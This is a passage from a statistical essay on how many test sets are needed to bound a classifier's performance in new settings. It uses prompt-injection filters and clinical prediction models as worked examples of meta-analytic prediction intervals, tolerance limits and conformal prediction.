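| 17 datasets, for a new dataset | 16.9 points | 45% to 100% |

The first row starts from 81.8%, the average over prompts. Its standard error is right for new prompts drawn from the same 17 datasets in the same proportions, but 33 times too small for the average over datasets. The 105,034 prompts carry about as much information on that average as 100 independent prompts (see the earlier section on clusters). The published interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, has the same problem because its method also treats the prompts as the sample.

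The formula gives 116% for the upper end of the last interval, which the table caps at 100%. The lower end is more useful because it shows that an operator who knows only that a new dataset resembles these 17 can't rule out an accuracy below 50%.

Knowing the type of attack would not help much. Fomin reports that scores vary more within a type than between types. Scores differ by 48 points between the two lists of harmful requests, by 36 among the three sets of planted instructions, and by 23 between the two sets that contain only jailbreaks.

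Knowing whether a dataset is benign or malicious helps more. The standard deviation of scores is 21 points across the six malicious datasets and 7 across the five benign ones. A single $\tau$ for all 17 datasets therefore mixes recall with the share of harmless prompts passed, even though their spreads are very different.

Accuracies on the six mixed-class datasets vary less than those on the full set of 17. They average 77.2%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. The confidence interval for the average runs from 65% to 89%, and the prediction interval from 43% to an impossible 111%. The prediction interval is about as wide as the one for all 17 datasets because, with only six datasets, the multiplier rises from 2.13 to 2.78.

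### Scores near 100%

An upper limit of 111% is a sign that the normal distribution fits badly near the top of the scale. A classifier that averages 95% can gain at most 5 points in a new setting but can lose far more. The usual remedy is to do the calculation on the logit scale,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and convert the ends of the interval back. The logit of 95% is 2.94. One unit up from there is 98.1% and one unit down is 87.5%, so an interval that is symmetric in logits is suitably lopsided in accuracy and never passes 100%.

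Snell and colleagues tested this choice by simulating a medical prediction model in 1,000 studies, each with 500,000 patients so that almost no noise remained. When the strength of the predictor varied between studies, the AUCs were often skewed, especially when their average was around 0.9. Converting them to logits removed most of the skew and did no harm when the AUCs weren't skewed. In real data from 25 general practices, the prediction interval for the AUC of a heart disease risk model was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale, while the average hardly changed.

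For Fomin's scores the choice of scale matters much more.

| Datasets | Prediction interval, original scale | Prediction interval, logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 45% to 116% | 18% to 99.6% |
| 6 mixed-class | 43% to 111% | 17% to 98.8% |

The logit intervals have sensible upper ends, but a lower end of 18% looks too pessimistic when the worst of 17 scores was 43%. This is partly due to the near-perfect scores on benign datasets. Dolly (99.6%) and OpenOrca (98.0%) are 1.6 points apart, but on the logit scale they are as far apart as 98.0% and 90.6%. Such gaps inflate the estimated spread, which extends the interval downwards as well. The logit model also implies that the probe scores 88% on a typical dataset, while the actual median is 79.4%. Logits are the better choice for scores of one kind that cluster near 100%, such as pass rates on harmless prompts. Neither scale fits a mixture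 of recall and pass rates well, so it is better to analyse the two separately.

*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests also reporting, beside the interval, the share of comparable settings expected to fall on the wrong side of a threshold. For all 17 datasets and a threshold of 70%, the estimated share below the threshold is 26% on the original scale and 24% on the logit scale, and 4 of the 17 actual scores (24%) are below it. The choice of scale matters only at the extremes. The estimated share of datasets below 50% is 3% on the original scale and 10% on the logit scale, and 17 datasets are too few to settle which is closer.

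### 469 clinical prediction models

The largest body of evidence on $\tau$ comes from medicine, where other hospitals often retest a published model on their own patients, which is called external validation. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 469 models of heart and circulatory disease, which had 1,603 external validations in total.

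The 2024 preprint *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* follows two of these models in detail. CRUSADE, a model for heart patients, had an AUC of 0.82 in its first external validation, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. Eight later validations gave AUCs from 0.51 to 0.81. The average over all nine was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first. A hospital that had read only the first report could have been too confident of an AUC of at least 0.77.

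The estimated $\tau$ for CRUSADE is 0.09, and the prediction interval for a new hospital is 0.50 to 0.89, so the model could be useless there or very good. This range is probably too narrow because it uses a multiplier of 1.96. Using the t-distribution for nine studies would widen it to about 0.47 to 0.92.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, has 83 external validations. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recalculated the confidence and prediction intervals for its AUC after each one. The widths fluctuated at first because a handful of studies gave very unstable estimates of $\tau$. As more studies were added, the confidence interval shrank steadily towards zero width, while the prediction interval levelled off. When the researchers assumed that $\tau$ was zero, both intervals became negligibly narrow after about 50 validations, which would have made the AUC at a new hospital look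 almost certain in advance.

Few models are tested this much. Of the 469 models, 239 (51%) had only one external validation, and 69 (15%) had five or more. Since most had too few validations to estimate $\tau$ individually, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated how $\tau$ is distributed across all 469. They assumed a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values, and found a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015. By my calculation from their fitted curve, about 95% of models would have a $\tau$ between 0.03 and 0.09, so CRUSADE is near the unstable end of that range.

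With a $\tau$ of 0.05, the prediction interval extends at least 0.1 on either side of the average, however many validations there are. For a model with an average AUC of 0.7, the interval therefore runs from about 0.6 to 0.8, which is poor to good by the usual standards in medicine.

Some of this variation has little to do with the model's quality. AUC is lower when patients are more alike, because the model has less to tell them apart by. If all patients had identical predictor values, any model would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. The rest of the variation comes from changes in how the predictors relate to the outcome. Van Leeuwen and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues both cite a study in which the typical AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on outside data, but van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to more similar patients, while Van Calster and colleagues attribute about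 a third. The adjusted AUC of 0.68 that Van Calster and colleagues report supports their estimate.

### Why estimates of τ collapse to zero

When a model has been validated only once, the usual methods cannot estimate $\tau$ and set it to zero. With two to four validations, they often still estimate zero, because they subtract the expected noise from the observed variance, and nothing is left if the few scores happen to lie close together.

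The simple estimate above is often zero even when $\tau$ is not. With three test sets of 100 examples each and accuracies around 90%, noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. If $\tau$ is also 3 points, the estimate would be zero 39% of the time. With ten such sets, it would still be zero 12% of the time. A developer who gets 90%, 91% and 89% on three small test sets therefore has little evidence that the classifier is stable.

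The resulting intervals can be badly wrong. If CRUSADE had a typical $\tau$ of 0.055, the interval of 0.77 to 0.87 from its first validation would have had only about a 46% chance of containing the true AUC at another hospital. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this by using the first one to five validations of each model to predict the AUC in the next. Intervals that assumed $\tau = 0$ contained the next AUC far too rarely. Intervals that estimated $\tau$ by REML did equally badly with one validation and came close to 95% coverage only with five or more.

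Five may be too few as a general rule. The intervals in that comparison also allowed for sampling noise in the new AUCs, and this extra width can hide an error in the estimate of $\tau$. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated studies with known true effects. The standard t-based intervals needed about 15 studies to get close to 95% coverage when $\tau$ was large compared with the noise, but were still two or three percentage points short with 100 studies when it was small.

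Newer methods account for uncertainty about $\tau$ throughout the calculation. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, draw a plausible value of $\tau^2$, then a plausible average given that value, and then a true effect for a new study. They repeat this many times and use the middle 95% of the resulting effects as the interval. Coverage was as good as or better than that of existing methods, though the intervals were modestly wider. A related method from Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, typically reached 95% coverage with more than three studies.

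However, intervals that cover 95% of settings on average can differ widely in how much each one covers. Mátrai and colleagues examined a bootstrap method whose average coverage was close to 95% even with very few studies. With five studies and a large $\tau$, about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the possible true effects, while a minority covered only 20% to 60% and brought the average down to about 95%. A developer with five test sets will probably get an interval that is too wide but may get one that is far too narrow, and can't tell which.

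### Borrowing τ from similar classifiers

A developer with few test sets can use a value of $\tau$ from classifiers that others have tested more widely. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tried the crudest version of this, which fixes $\tau$ at 0.055 for every model. Its intervals contained the next AUC close to 95% of the time, even after a single validation. Two Bayesian versions, which used the whole distribution of $\tau$ instead of one value, did about as well.

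One of the Bayesian versions also used the average AUC across models, which was 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.07. This adjusts an unusually good first result towards that average. With one validation, it reduced the typical prediction error by about one percentage point.

CRUSADE's first validation illustrates both the benefit and the limits:

| Method | Range for a new hospital | Later AUCs inside the range |
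|---|---|---|
| Assume τ = 0 | 0.77 to 0.87 | 2 of 8 |
| Fix τ at 0.055 | 0.66 to 0.98 | 4 of 8 |
| Also borrow the average AUC | about 0.64 to 0.92 | 4 or 5 of 8 |

The last count depends on rounding. Borrowing $\tau$ gives a much more realistic range than assuming no spread, but CRUSADE's scores varied more than those of most models, so the borrowed value was too small for it. Ranges with 95% coverage over many models can still be too narrow for an unusual one.

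A borrowed value for the spread matters more when a developer has less data. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), switching from a very loose assumption about the spread to a tight one narrowed the interval for the average effect by 18.4% with 9 cancer trials, but by only 5.4% with 54 trials of a diabetes drug.

A borrowed $\tau$ must come from cases that vary for similar reasons and use the same measure. In genetics, a particular pairing of a gene variant and a regulatory protein may appear in only a few studies, so *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) builds the prior for $\tau$ from many other pairings of the same kind. Even closely related quantities may need separate priors. Medical researchers have long had estimates of how much a treatment's overall effect varies between trials, but not of how much the difference in effect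 between patient groups varies. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) had to derive priors for the variation in that difference from over 3,000 meta-analyses.

The cardiology $\tau$ of 0.055 is far too small to use for a prompt filter. On Fomin's six mixed-class datasets, the probe's AUC ran from 0.655 to 0.994, a range of 0.34, while six draws from a normal distribution with that $\tau$ would typically span about 0.14. The deception probes in the previous section varied even more, with AUCs from 0.374 to 0.984 on ten datasets.

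Other prompt filters are a better source. Fomin tested several variants on the same 17 datasets, and their standard deviations can be worked out from the published accuracies:

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 27 | 81.4% | 15.9 points |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 31 (the main probe) | 80.6% | 16.4 points |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 | 81.8% | 18.0 points |
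| Small neural network, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 31 | 79.7% | 19.7 points |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 | 77.4% | 22.2 points |
| Probe on sparse autoencoder features, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 27 | 76.4% | 23.3 points |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | 76.1% | 24.0 points |

A developer with a new probe and only three test sets could reasonably assume a $\tau$ of about 20 points for accuracy on datasets like these. The main probe's $\tau$ of 16.4 is among the lowest in the table, so using that value would risk making the interval too narrow. Because the seven classifiers share their test datasets, the table shows how $\tau$ depends on the classifier but not how it would change with a different collection of prompts.

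### Is any model ever validated?

Van Leeuwen and colleagues chose the preprint's title to support a claim by Van Calster and colleagues, who argue that nobody can truly validate a prediction model. Researchers often declare a model "validated" if its AUC at one outside hospital exceeds a target such as 0.7, or if the confidence interval there includes the original AUC. Van Calster and colleagues say neither test has any scientific basis. The second test is also easier to pass with fewer patients, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes it more likely to include the original AUC.

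Hospitals differ in ways that a single test can't reveal. A neural network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split of its own data. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and details such as the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. The network had apparently been using signs of how the hospital handled each patient, which another hospital might not share.

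Performance also changes over time, and some measures don't show it. Among 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, EuroSCORE's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, but the model overestimated deaths by more at the end than at the start. It predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% at the end, when 2.8% died.

One reply is that hospitals don't need a universal guarantee, because each can test the model on its own patients. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing external validation with local tests before every installation and regularly afterwards. Its main example is a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three healthcare systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. The company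 has since said it will adapt the new version to each site. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that researchers should test a model on the population it is meant for, not whatever dataset is convenient.

The two-level model supports this reply. Tests elsewhere can never narrow the range for a new site below $\pm 1.96\,\tau$. A local test of $n$ randomly chosen examples has a margin of about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the two are equal when

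$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}$$

If accuracy averages 85% across sites, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 10 points, then $n$ is about 13 labelled examples. That many examples from one site would let you estimate its accuracy about as precisely as an unlimited number of test sets from other sites.

Results from other sites can slightly improve the estimate from a small local test. Suppose the filter that averaged 87% across ten websites gets 39 of 50 prompts right at an eleventh. The local result alone gives 78%, with a margin of 11.5 points. Combining it with the results from the other ten sites, weighted by the inverse of each variance, gives 80%, with a margin of about 10 points.

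Local testing is much less convenient for measuring a filter's recall. If 1% of a site's prompts are malicious, an operator would have to label about 1,300 random prompts to find 13 attacks. A new service may have no traffic to label. In such cases, Youssef and colleagues suggest running the model in "silent mode", which means staff record its outputs and compare them with the correct labels but don't act on them. They acknowledge the argument that a model tested on a similar population might be safe to use at once, but note that there is no validated way to measure how similar two populations are.

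The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital starts using a model, and monitoring afterwards. Testing in many places is still useful to a company deciding whether to sell a classifier, or to a buyer choosing between several before it has local data. A local test result also goes out of date, because next year's inputs at the same site are in effect another setting, with its own deviation.

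## How many test sets a guarantee requires

Because the prediction interval in the last section assumes normally distributed scores, it included accuracies of up to 116% for Fomin's 17 datasets. The guarantees below avoid that assumption by counting test sets. They hold for any distribution of scores, provided that the tested settings are a fair sample of those where the classifier will run, but they require more test sets than most developers have.

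### The chance that the next setting is the worst yet

Suppose a developer tests a filter in three settings and then installs it in a fourth. If nothing sets the fourth apart in advance, each of the four is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one has a 1 in 4 chance of being the worst. With $K$ tested settings,

$$P(\text{new score} < \text{lowest of the } K \text{ scores}) \le \frac{1}{K+1}$$

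The chance that a new score falls below the lowest of $K$ earlier scores is $1/(K+1)$, or less if scores tie. That is at most 10% with nine test sets and at most 5% with 19. By the same argument, the new score falls below the $r$-th lowest with probability at most $r/(K+1)$.

The rule assumes that the settings are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if an operator picks the new site because it is unusual, if attacks have changed since the tests, or if attackers search for the inputs on which a filter does worst.

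Under the rule, a new dataset has at most a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of scoring below 42.8%, the lowest score among Fomin's 17 datasets. The normal model put only 2.5% of new datasets below 45%. That is a stronger claim from the same data, and it depends on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Strictly, the rule also requires one fixed classifier, but each of Fomin's scores comes from a slightly different one.

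### Guaranteeing a share of settings

The 5% risk with 19 test sets is an average over all the samples of settings a developer might draw. If a developer draws 19 easy settings, the lowest score will be high, and the classifier may score below it in far more than 5% of other settings.

To allow for such luck, suppose that a share $\gamma$ of all settings fail some bar, such as 80% accuracy. If the developer draws $K$ settings independently, the chance that every one of them clears the bar is $(1-\gamma)^K$. To be 95% sure that no more than a share $\gamma$ fail, the developer needs

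$$(1-\gamma)^K \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad K \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\gamma)} \approx \frac{3}{\gamma}$$

This is the $3/n$ rule for error-free tests, with test sets in place of examples. The bar can be the lowest score in the sample. That score is too high only if all $K$ settings score above the level that a share $\gamma$ of settings fall below, which again has probability $(1-\gamma)^K$. Statisticians call the result a tolerance limit.

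With 19 test sets, there is a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) that the classifier would score below the lowest observed score in more than 5% of settings. At 95% confidence, 19 sets guarantee only that the classifier does at least as well in 85% of settings as in the worst one tested. Guaranteeing this for 95% of settings takes 59 test sets.

A developer can also permit a few failures. With one, the condition becomes

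$$(1-\gamma)^K + K\gamma(1-\gamma)^{K-1} \le 0.05$$

| Share of settings that clear the bar | Sets needed, no failures | Sets needed, one failure | Sets needed, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A plan that permits failures gives a good classifier a better chance of passing. If a classifier fails the bar in 2% of settings, the claim that at least 95% clear it is true, but the classifier has only a 30% chance of passing a test with 59 sets and no permitted failures. That chance rises to 44% with 93 sets and one permitted failure, and to 55% with 124 sets and two.

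The developer has to choose the row and column before testing. Suppose they plan on 59 sets, see one failure and extend the test to 93. The chance of wrongly passing a classifier that fails in 5% of settings rises from 5% to about 7.5%, because the classifier could pass at either 59 or 93 sets.

If a classifier passes on one test set, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would pass in at least 5% of settings. About half of the clinical models in the last section had a single external validation. Fomin's probe was tested on 17 datasets, which is enough to conclude with the same confidence that it would score 42.8% or more on at least 84% of similar datasets. It scored below 70% on four of the 17, so the best estimate is that it would do so on about a quarter of similar datasets, but the share could be as high as 46%.

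Public benchmarks seldom have enough settings for the lower rows of the table. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang count three to six settings in each of the seven image collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. Six successes would guarantee success in only 61% of settings. Five of the ten datasets in WILDS have at least 59 settings, but that count includes the settings used for training.

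### Noise within each test set

So far we have treated each measured score as the true score in its setting. With a finite test set, a setting whose true accuracy is just below the bar will clear it about half the time. In the worst case, when all the failing settings are of this kind, 59 successes guarantee that about 90% of settings meet the bar, instead of 95%.

The remedy is to claim slightly less than the measurements show. Suppose every test set clears a bar of 85%, and the developer claims only that true accuracy is at least 80% in most settings. Call the 5-point margin $\varepsilon$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any true accuracy, a setting below 80% will score 85% or more on $n$ independent examples with probability at most

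$$\eta = e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If a share $\gamma$ of settings are really below 80%, each tested setting clears the bar with probability at most $1-\gamma(1-\eta)$, so the developer needs

$$\big(1-\gamma(1-\eta)\big)^K \le 0.05$$

With 600 examples in each set, $\eta$ is 5%, and guaranteeing 95% of settings takes 62 sets instead of 59. With 300 examples in each set, $\eta$ is 22%, and the same guarantee takes 76 sets. A 2-point margin would need about 3,750 examples per set to keep $\eta$ at 5%.

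This calculation covers one fixed classifier. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, give sample sizes that cover every classifier in a family at once, so a developer can train on the same data. Let $\delta$ be the permitted risk of a wrong conclusion, such as 5%. They allot half of it to an unlucky draw of settings and divide the other half equally among the $m$ settings, to cover unlucky draws of examples:

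$$m = m\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2},\, \varepsilon_2\right), \qquad n = n\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2m},\, \varepsilon_1\right)$$

For a given risk and precision, the family requires $m(\cdot)$ settings and $n(\cdot)$ examples per setting. If a classifier's measured error is within the limit in all $m$ tested settings, then with probability $1-\delta$ its true error exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon_1$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon_2$ of all settings.

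For a single fixed classifier, with $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ both at 5%, this division of the risk gives 72 sets of about 1,600 examples. That is much more than 62 sets of 600, because all 72 measurements must be accurate at once. But adding settings increases $n$ only modestly, since $n$ grows with the logarithm of $m$. When the threshold applies to recall, every set used to test a filter must contain $n$ malicious prompts.

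### Conformal prediction across settings

Another approach lets the classifier give more than one answer when it is unsure. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated frequency. A prompt filter could output "malicious", "benign" or both, and an operator could send every prompt with both labels to a human reviewer.

The usual version assumes that all examples come from one setting. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, extend it to new settings, which they call environments. Suppose the aim is that, in 95% of new settings, the output contains the right label for at least 90% of inputs. The procedure is as follows:

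1. Divide the available settings at random into two groups, and train the classifier on the first.
2. For every example in the second group, compute how implausible the classifier finds the right label, for instance as one minus the probability it gives that label.
3. In each setting of the second group, find the threshold that would include the right label for 90% of examples. With $n$ examples, this is the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the implausibility values, where the brackets mean rounding up.
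4. Sort the $K$ thresholds from these settings and take the $\lceil 0.95(K+1)\rceil$-th smallest.
5. In a new setting, output every label whose implausibility is no higher than that threshold.

The method works because the new setting's threshold, though unknown, is exchangeable with the other $K$. With 19 settings in the second group, step 4 takes the 19th smallest threshold, which is the largest. The new setting's threshold exceeds it with probability at most 1 in 20, by the same rule as before. With 18 settings, $0.95 \times 19$ is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, so step 4 would need the 19th smallest of 18 thresholds. No such threshold exists, so the method can keep the guarantee only by outputting every label for every input.

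The largest of 19 thresholds can be very lenient. If the filter does badly in one setting and the threshold there is 0.97, the filter will output "benign" for any prompt it considers at least 3% likely to be benign. A prompt it considers 90% likely to be malicious would then get both labels and go to a reviewer.

The 19 settings are in addition to those in the training group. A second version needs only 19 settings in total because it holds out each one in turn, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing, instead of splitting them into groups. It outputs every label that at least one of the 19 resulting classifiers would include. This extra caution solves the problem noted above, that each of Fomin's scores belongs to a different classifier.

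Duchi and colleagues tried both versions on measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, from 15 electrodes with about 20,000 readings each. They repeatedly chose five electrodes at random to build the predictor and tested it on the other ten. For any permitted risk below 0.33, conformal prediction returned the entire range of possible values, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. The five electrodes supplied about 100,000 readings, but the $1/(K+1)$ rule depends on the number of electrodes, and with two left for step 3 it allows no risk below a third.

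They also classified animals in photographs from 219 wildlife cameras, using 50 cameras to build the predictor. Half of 50 is 25, more than the 19 needed for a 5% risk. The split version gave smaller sets of labels here, although holding out one setting at a time had worked better with five electrodes.

A few labelled examples from the new setting can make the output more useful. Duchi and colleagues labelled 20 photographs from each camera, used them to estimate how hard that camera's images were, and scaled the thresholds accordingly. The guarantee still held, and the sets of labels were smaller on average because one unusually hard camera no longer determined the threshold for all the others.

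Tsibulsky and colleagues tested a similar but more cautious method on the tumour images in WILDS, treating each patient as a setting. The method includes a label if any training patient's threshold would include it. Recall was at least 90% for both labels in 93% of new patients, compared with 63% for the ordinary classifier. But the method returned an average of 1.79 labels out of two, so for most images it returned both labels and did not choose between them. Their own training method, which penalises large sets, averaged 1.05 labels and reached the 90% recall target in 71% of patients.

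### Choosing among classifiers on the same test sets

Developers often test several classifiers and keep the best. Suppose 20 candidates each fail in 10% of settings. Each has a 4.7% chance of passing on all 29 test sets. If their results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes on all 29, and the developer would choose that one.

The simplest correction multiplies the risk by the number of candidates $M$:

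$$M(1-\gamma)^K \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad K \ge \frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{-\ln(1-\gamma)}$$

For 20 candidates and a guarantee for 95% of settings, this raises the number of test sets from 59 to 117. The number doubles because 20 happens to be one divided by 0.05. The number of sets needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 72 for two candidates to 194 for 1,000.

The correction covers the worst case, in which the candidates fail in different settings. Twenty nearly identical probes would tend to fail together, so they would need a smaller correction. Even so, choosing a candidate on one group of test sets and confirming the choice on another often takes fewer test sets overall. Choosing on 20 sets and confirming on 59 new ones takes 79 instead of 117, although 20 sets may not be enough to identify the best candidate.

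The last section compared seven filters on Fomin's 17 datasets. If an operator picks the best one, the share of similar datasets on which that filter is guaranteed to score no lower than its worst result falls from 84% to 75%.

### Training a classifier to work in new settings

Training is also a choice among candidates, but there are infinitely many of them, so $\ln M$ can no longer measure the penalty. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, replace $\ln M$ with the domain shattering dimension, which measures how freely a family of classifiers can do well in some settings (their "domains") and badly in others.

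To define it, fix an error limit, say 30%, and a margin, say 10 points. A group of settings is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, the family contains a classifier with an error below 20% throughout one part and above 30% throughout the other. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered group. In this invented example, the family has four classifiers:

| Classifier | Error on emails | Error on chats |
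|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 10% |
| D | 40% | 40% |

The table contains all four combinations of good and bad, so the family shatters the two settings and its dimension is 2. A developer with only email data can't tell A from B, and one with only chat data can't tell A from C. If the family held only A and D, the dimension would be 1 and data from either setting would be enough to find A.

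Write $D$ for the dimension. Dwork and colleagues assume that at least one classifier in the family does well in every setting. The developer trains on $K$ settings and picks the classifier with the lowest error in its worst setting. With high probability, the share of new settings in which it exceeds the limit is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{D\log^2 K + \log(1/\delta)}{K}$$

The number of settings needed is therefore roughly proportional to $D/\gamma$, apart from logarithmic factors. No training method can do much better in general, because in some cases constructed to be hard, any method needs at least $D/(16\gamma)$ settings. That is 63 settings when the dimension $D$ is 50 and $\gamma$ is 5%.

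Choosing a classifier by its error in the worst setting matters because ordinary training minimises the error on the pooled data. Suppose one classifier has an error of 30% in every setting, and another has an error of 0% in half of the settings and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training would select the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it is no better than guessing in half of the settings.

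The domain shattering dimension is hard to compute for a real classifier. Dwork and colleagues bound it using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of individual examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension times $\log(1/\text{margin})$. For a linear classifier, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features, so a linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097. The resulting bound is far too high to guide data collection. The actual domain shattering dimension can be much smaller, and it is 1 if every classifier in the family has nearly the same error in all settings.

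Tsibulsky and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they prove that linear classifiers with two or more features can shatter any number of settings. The results differ because their definition requires no margin between success and failure. In their construction, the gap between the two roughly halves with each added setting. With ten settings and a target recall of 90%, it is less than 0.002 percentage points, too small for any operator to care about. They address the problem by restricting the settings, for example by assuming that the features of each class follow normal distributions with the same covariance up to scale. The number of settings needed then grows with $d/\varepsilon_2^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. Leaving out the unknown constant, that is about 1.6 million settings for two classes, 4,096 features and an $\varepsilon_2$ of 10%, compared with 29 for testing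 a finished probe to the same standard.

These are worst cases, and real training usually needs far fewer settings. In *Lost Domain Generalization*, Wang and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases halving the excess error takes four times as many settings, even with unlimited examples from each. They also trained classifiers on coloured digits, where how well colour predicts the label varies between settings, and tested them where colour carries no information about the label. Ordinary training reached 67.0% accuracy with 4 settings, 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192. Random errors in the labels limit accuracy to 75%, so ten settings brought most of the possible gain. But these settings differ only in how well colour predicts the label, while real settings differ in many ways at once.

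### Settings that nobody sampled

All the guarantees above assume that the tested settings and the new one are drawn from the same population. But a rural clinic may not resemble any of the research hospitals that supplied the data. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) ask what can be guaranteed when an adversary picks both the $k$ training settings and the new one. No fixed level of accuracy can be, since the training hospitals might all be identical and the clinic completely different.

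The guarantee is only relative. The data give no reason to prefer one classifier to another among those in the family whose error is within a limit at all $k$ hospitals, so the trained classifier only has to do about as well at the clinic as the worst of them. Even the worst one does well there if the hospitals are informative about the clinic. Otherwise, the guarantee still holds but isn't useful.

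This takes a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to $dk$, where $d$ is now the VC dimension. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the hospitals, the number falls to about $d/\gamma$, however many hospitals there are. With 1,000 hospitals and a $\gamma$ of 5%, the developer needs 50 times fewer labels, because they can be collected from a random selection of hospitals.

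The relaxation reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of settings. When the hospitals are a random sample, the number observed must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the share of new hospitals where the classifier may fail rises by $\gamma$. A labelled sample from the clinic reduces the worst-case number of labels needed from the hospitals only once it is large enough to train a classifier by itself. Testing a finished classifier at the clinic, as in the last section, takes far fewer examples than training one.

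### Why no number of settings bounds the worst one

Suppose a filter works perfectly except in one setting out of every 1,000, where it catches nothing. A developer who tests 59 settings has a 94% chance of missing all such failures. Testing more settings can still miss rarer failures. For any number $K$ of settings tested, a kind of setting that makes up a share $1/(20K)$ of the population will be absent from the sample about 95% of the time. If the filter fails only in that kind of setting, the test results will then be the same as those of a filter that never fails, so no calculation based on them can rule the failure out.

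Conformal prediction has the same limit. Its guarantee covers 95% of new settings, so a particular hospital may be among the other 5%. Duchi and colleagues prove that a guarantee for each individual setting is essentially impossible when there is a continuous range of settings. For numerical predictions, a method with such a guarantee would have to return infinitely wide intervals most of the time in almost every setting.

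A bound on the worst case requires either an assumption about how far settings can differ or a test of every setting in a finite list. Dwork, Hu and Shao give an example of such an assumption. Suppose each input's correct label is the same in every setting, and each input is between half and twice as common in every setting as in some reference distribution. An input's frequency can then differ by at most a factor of four between any two settings, so a classifier with a true error of 5% in one setting has an error of at most 20% in any other.

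Test scores cannot confirm this assumption, because it also covers untested settings. It would be hard to defend for a prompt filter, because a new kind of attack that never occurs in the reference distribution violates it. The filter's error on such prompts could be anything up to 100%.

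## Overlapping test sets and how to spend a labelling budget

The guarantees in the last section assume that each test set is drawn independently from the population of settings. But published datasets often share an author, a template, a labelling rule or the language model that wrote their prompts. If a classifier does unusually well on one set, it will tend to do well on related sets, so 20 sets can provide much less information than 20 independent ones.

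Collections of malicious prompts overlap a lot. Mosscap and Gandalf, two sets of attempts to extract a password, both come from Lakera, and their prompts begin with the same instructions and the same secret password, so Fomin merged them. Mosscap also has eight levels of difficulty, and a less careful developer could have reported it as eight test sets.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one released set of jailbreaks all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. They built a replacement with 850 different requests, but 520 of these come from AdvBench, so testing a filter on both the replacement and AdvBench repeats those requests.

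Test sets can overlap in their labels even when their prompts have nothing in common. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports a finding by Kohli that nine language models from seven families, used as judges on three datasets, gave about as much information as two independent judges. Test sets labelled by such models will share many mistakes.

### The effective number of test sets

The design effect, derived earlier for clusters of examples, also applies to whole test sets. Suppose the deviations $u_j$ of any two sets have correlation $\rho$, and each set is large enough for sampling noise to be negligible. The number of independent sets that would carry the same information about the average score is

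$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

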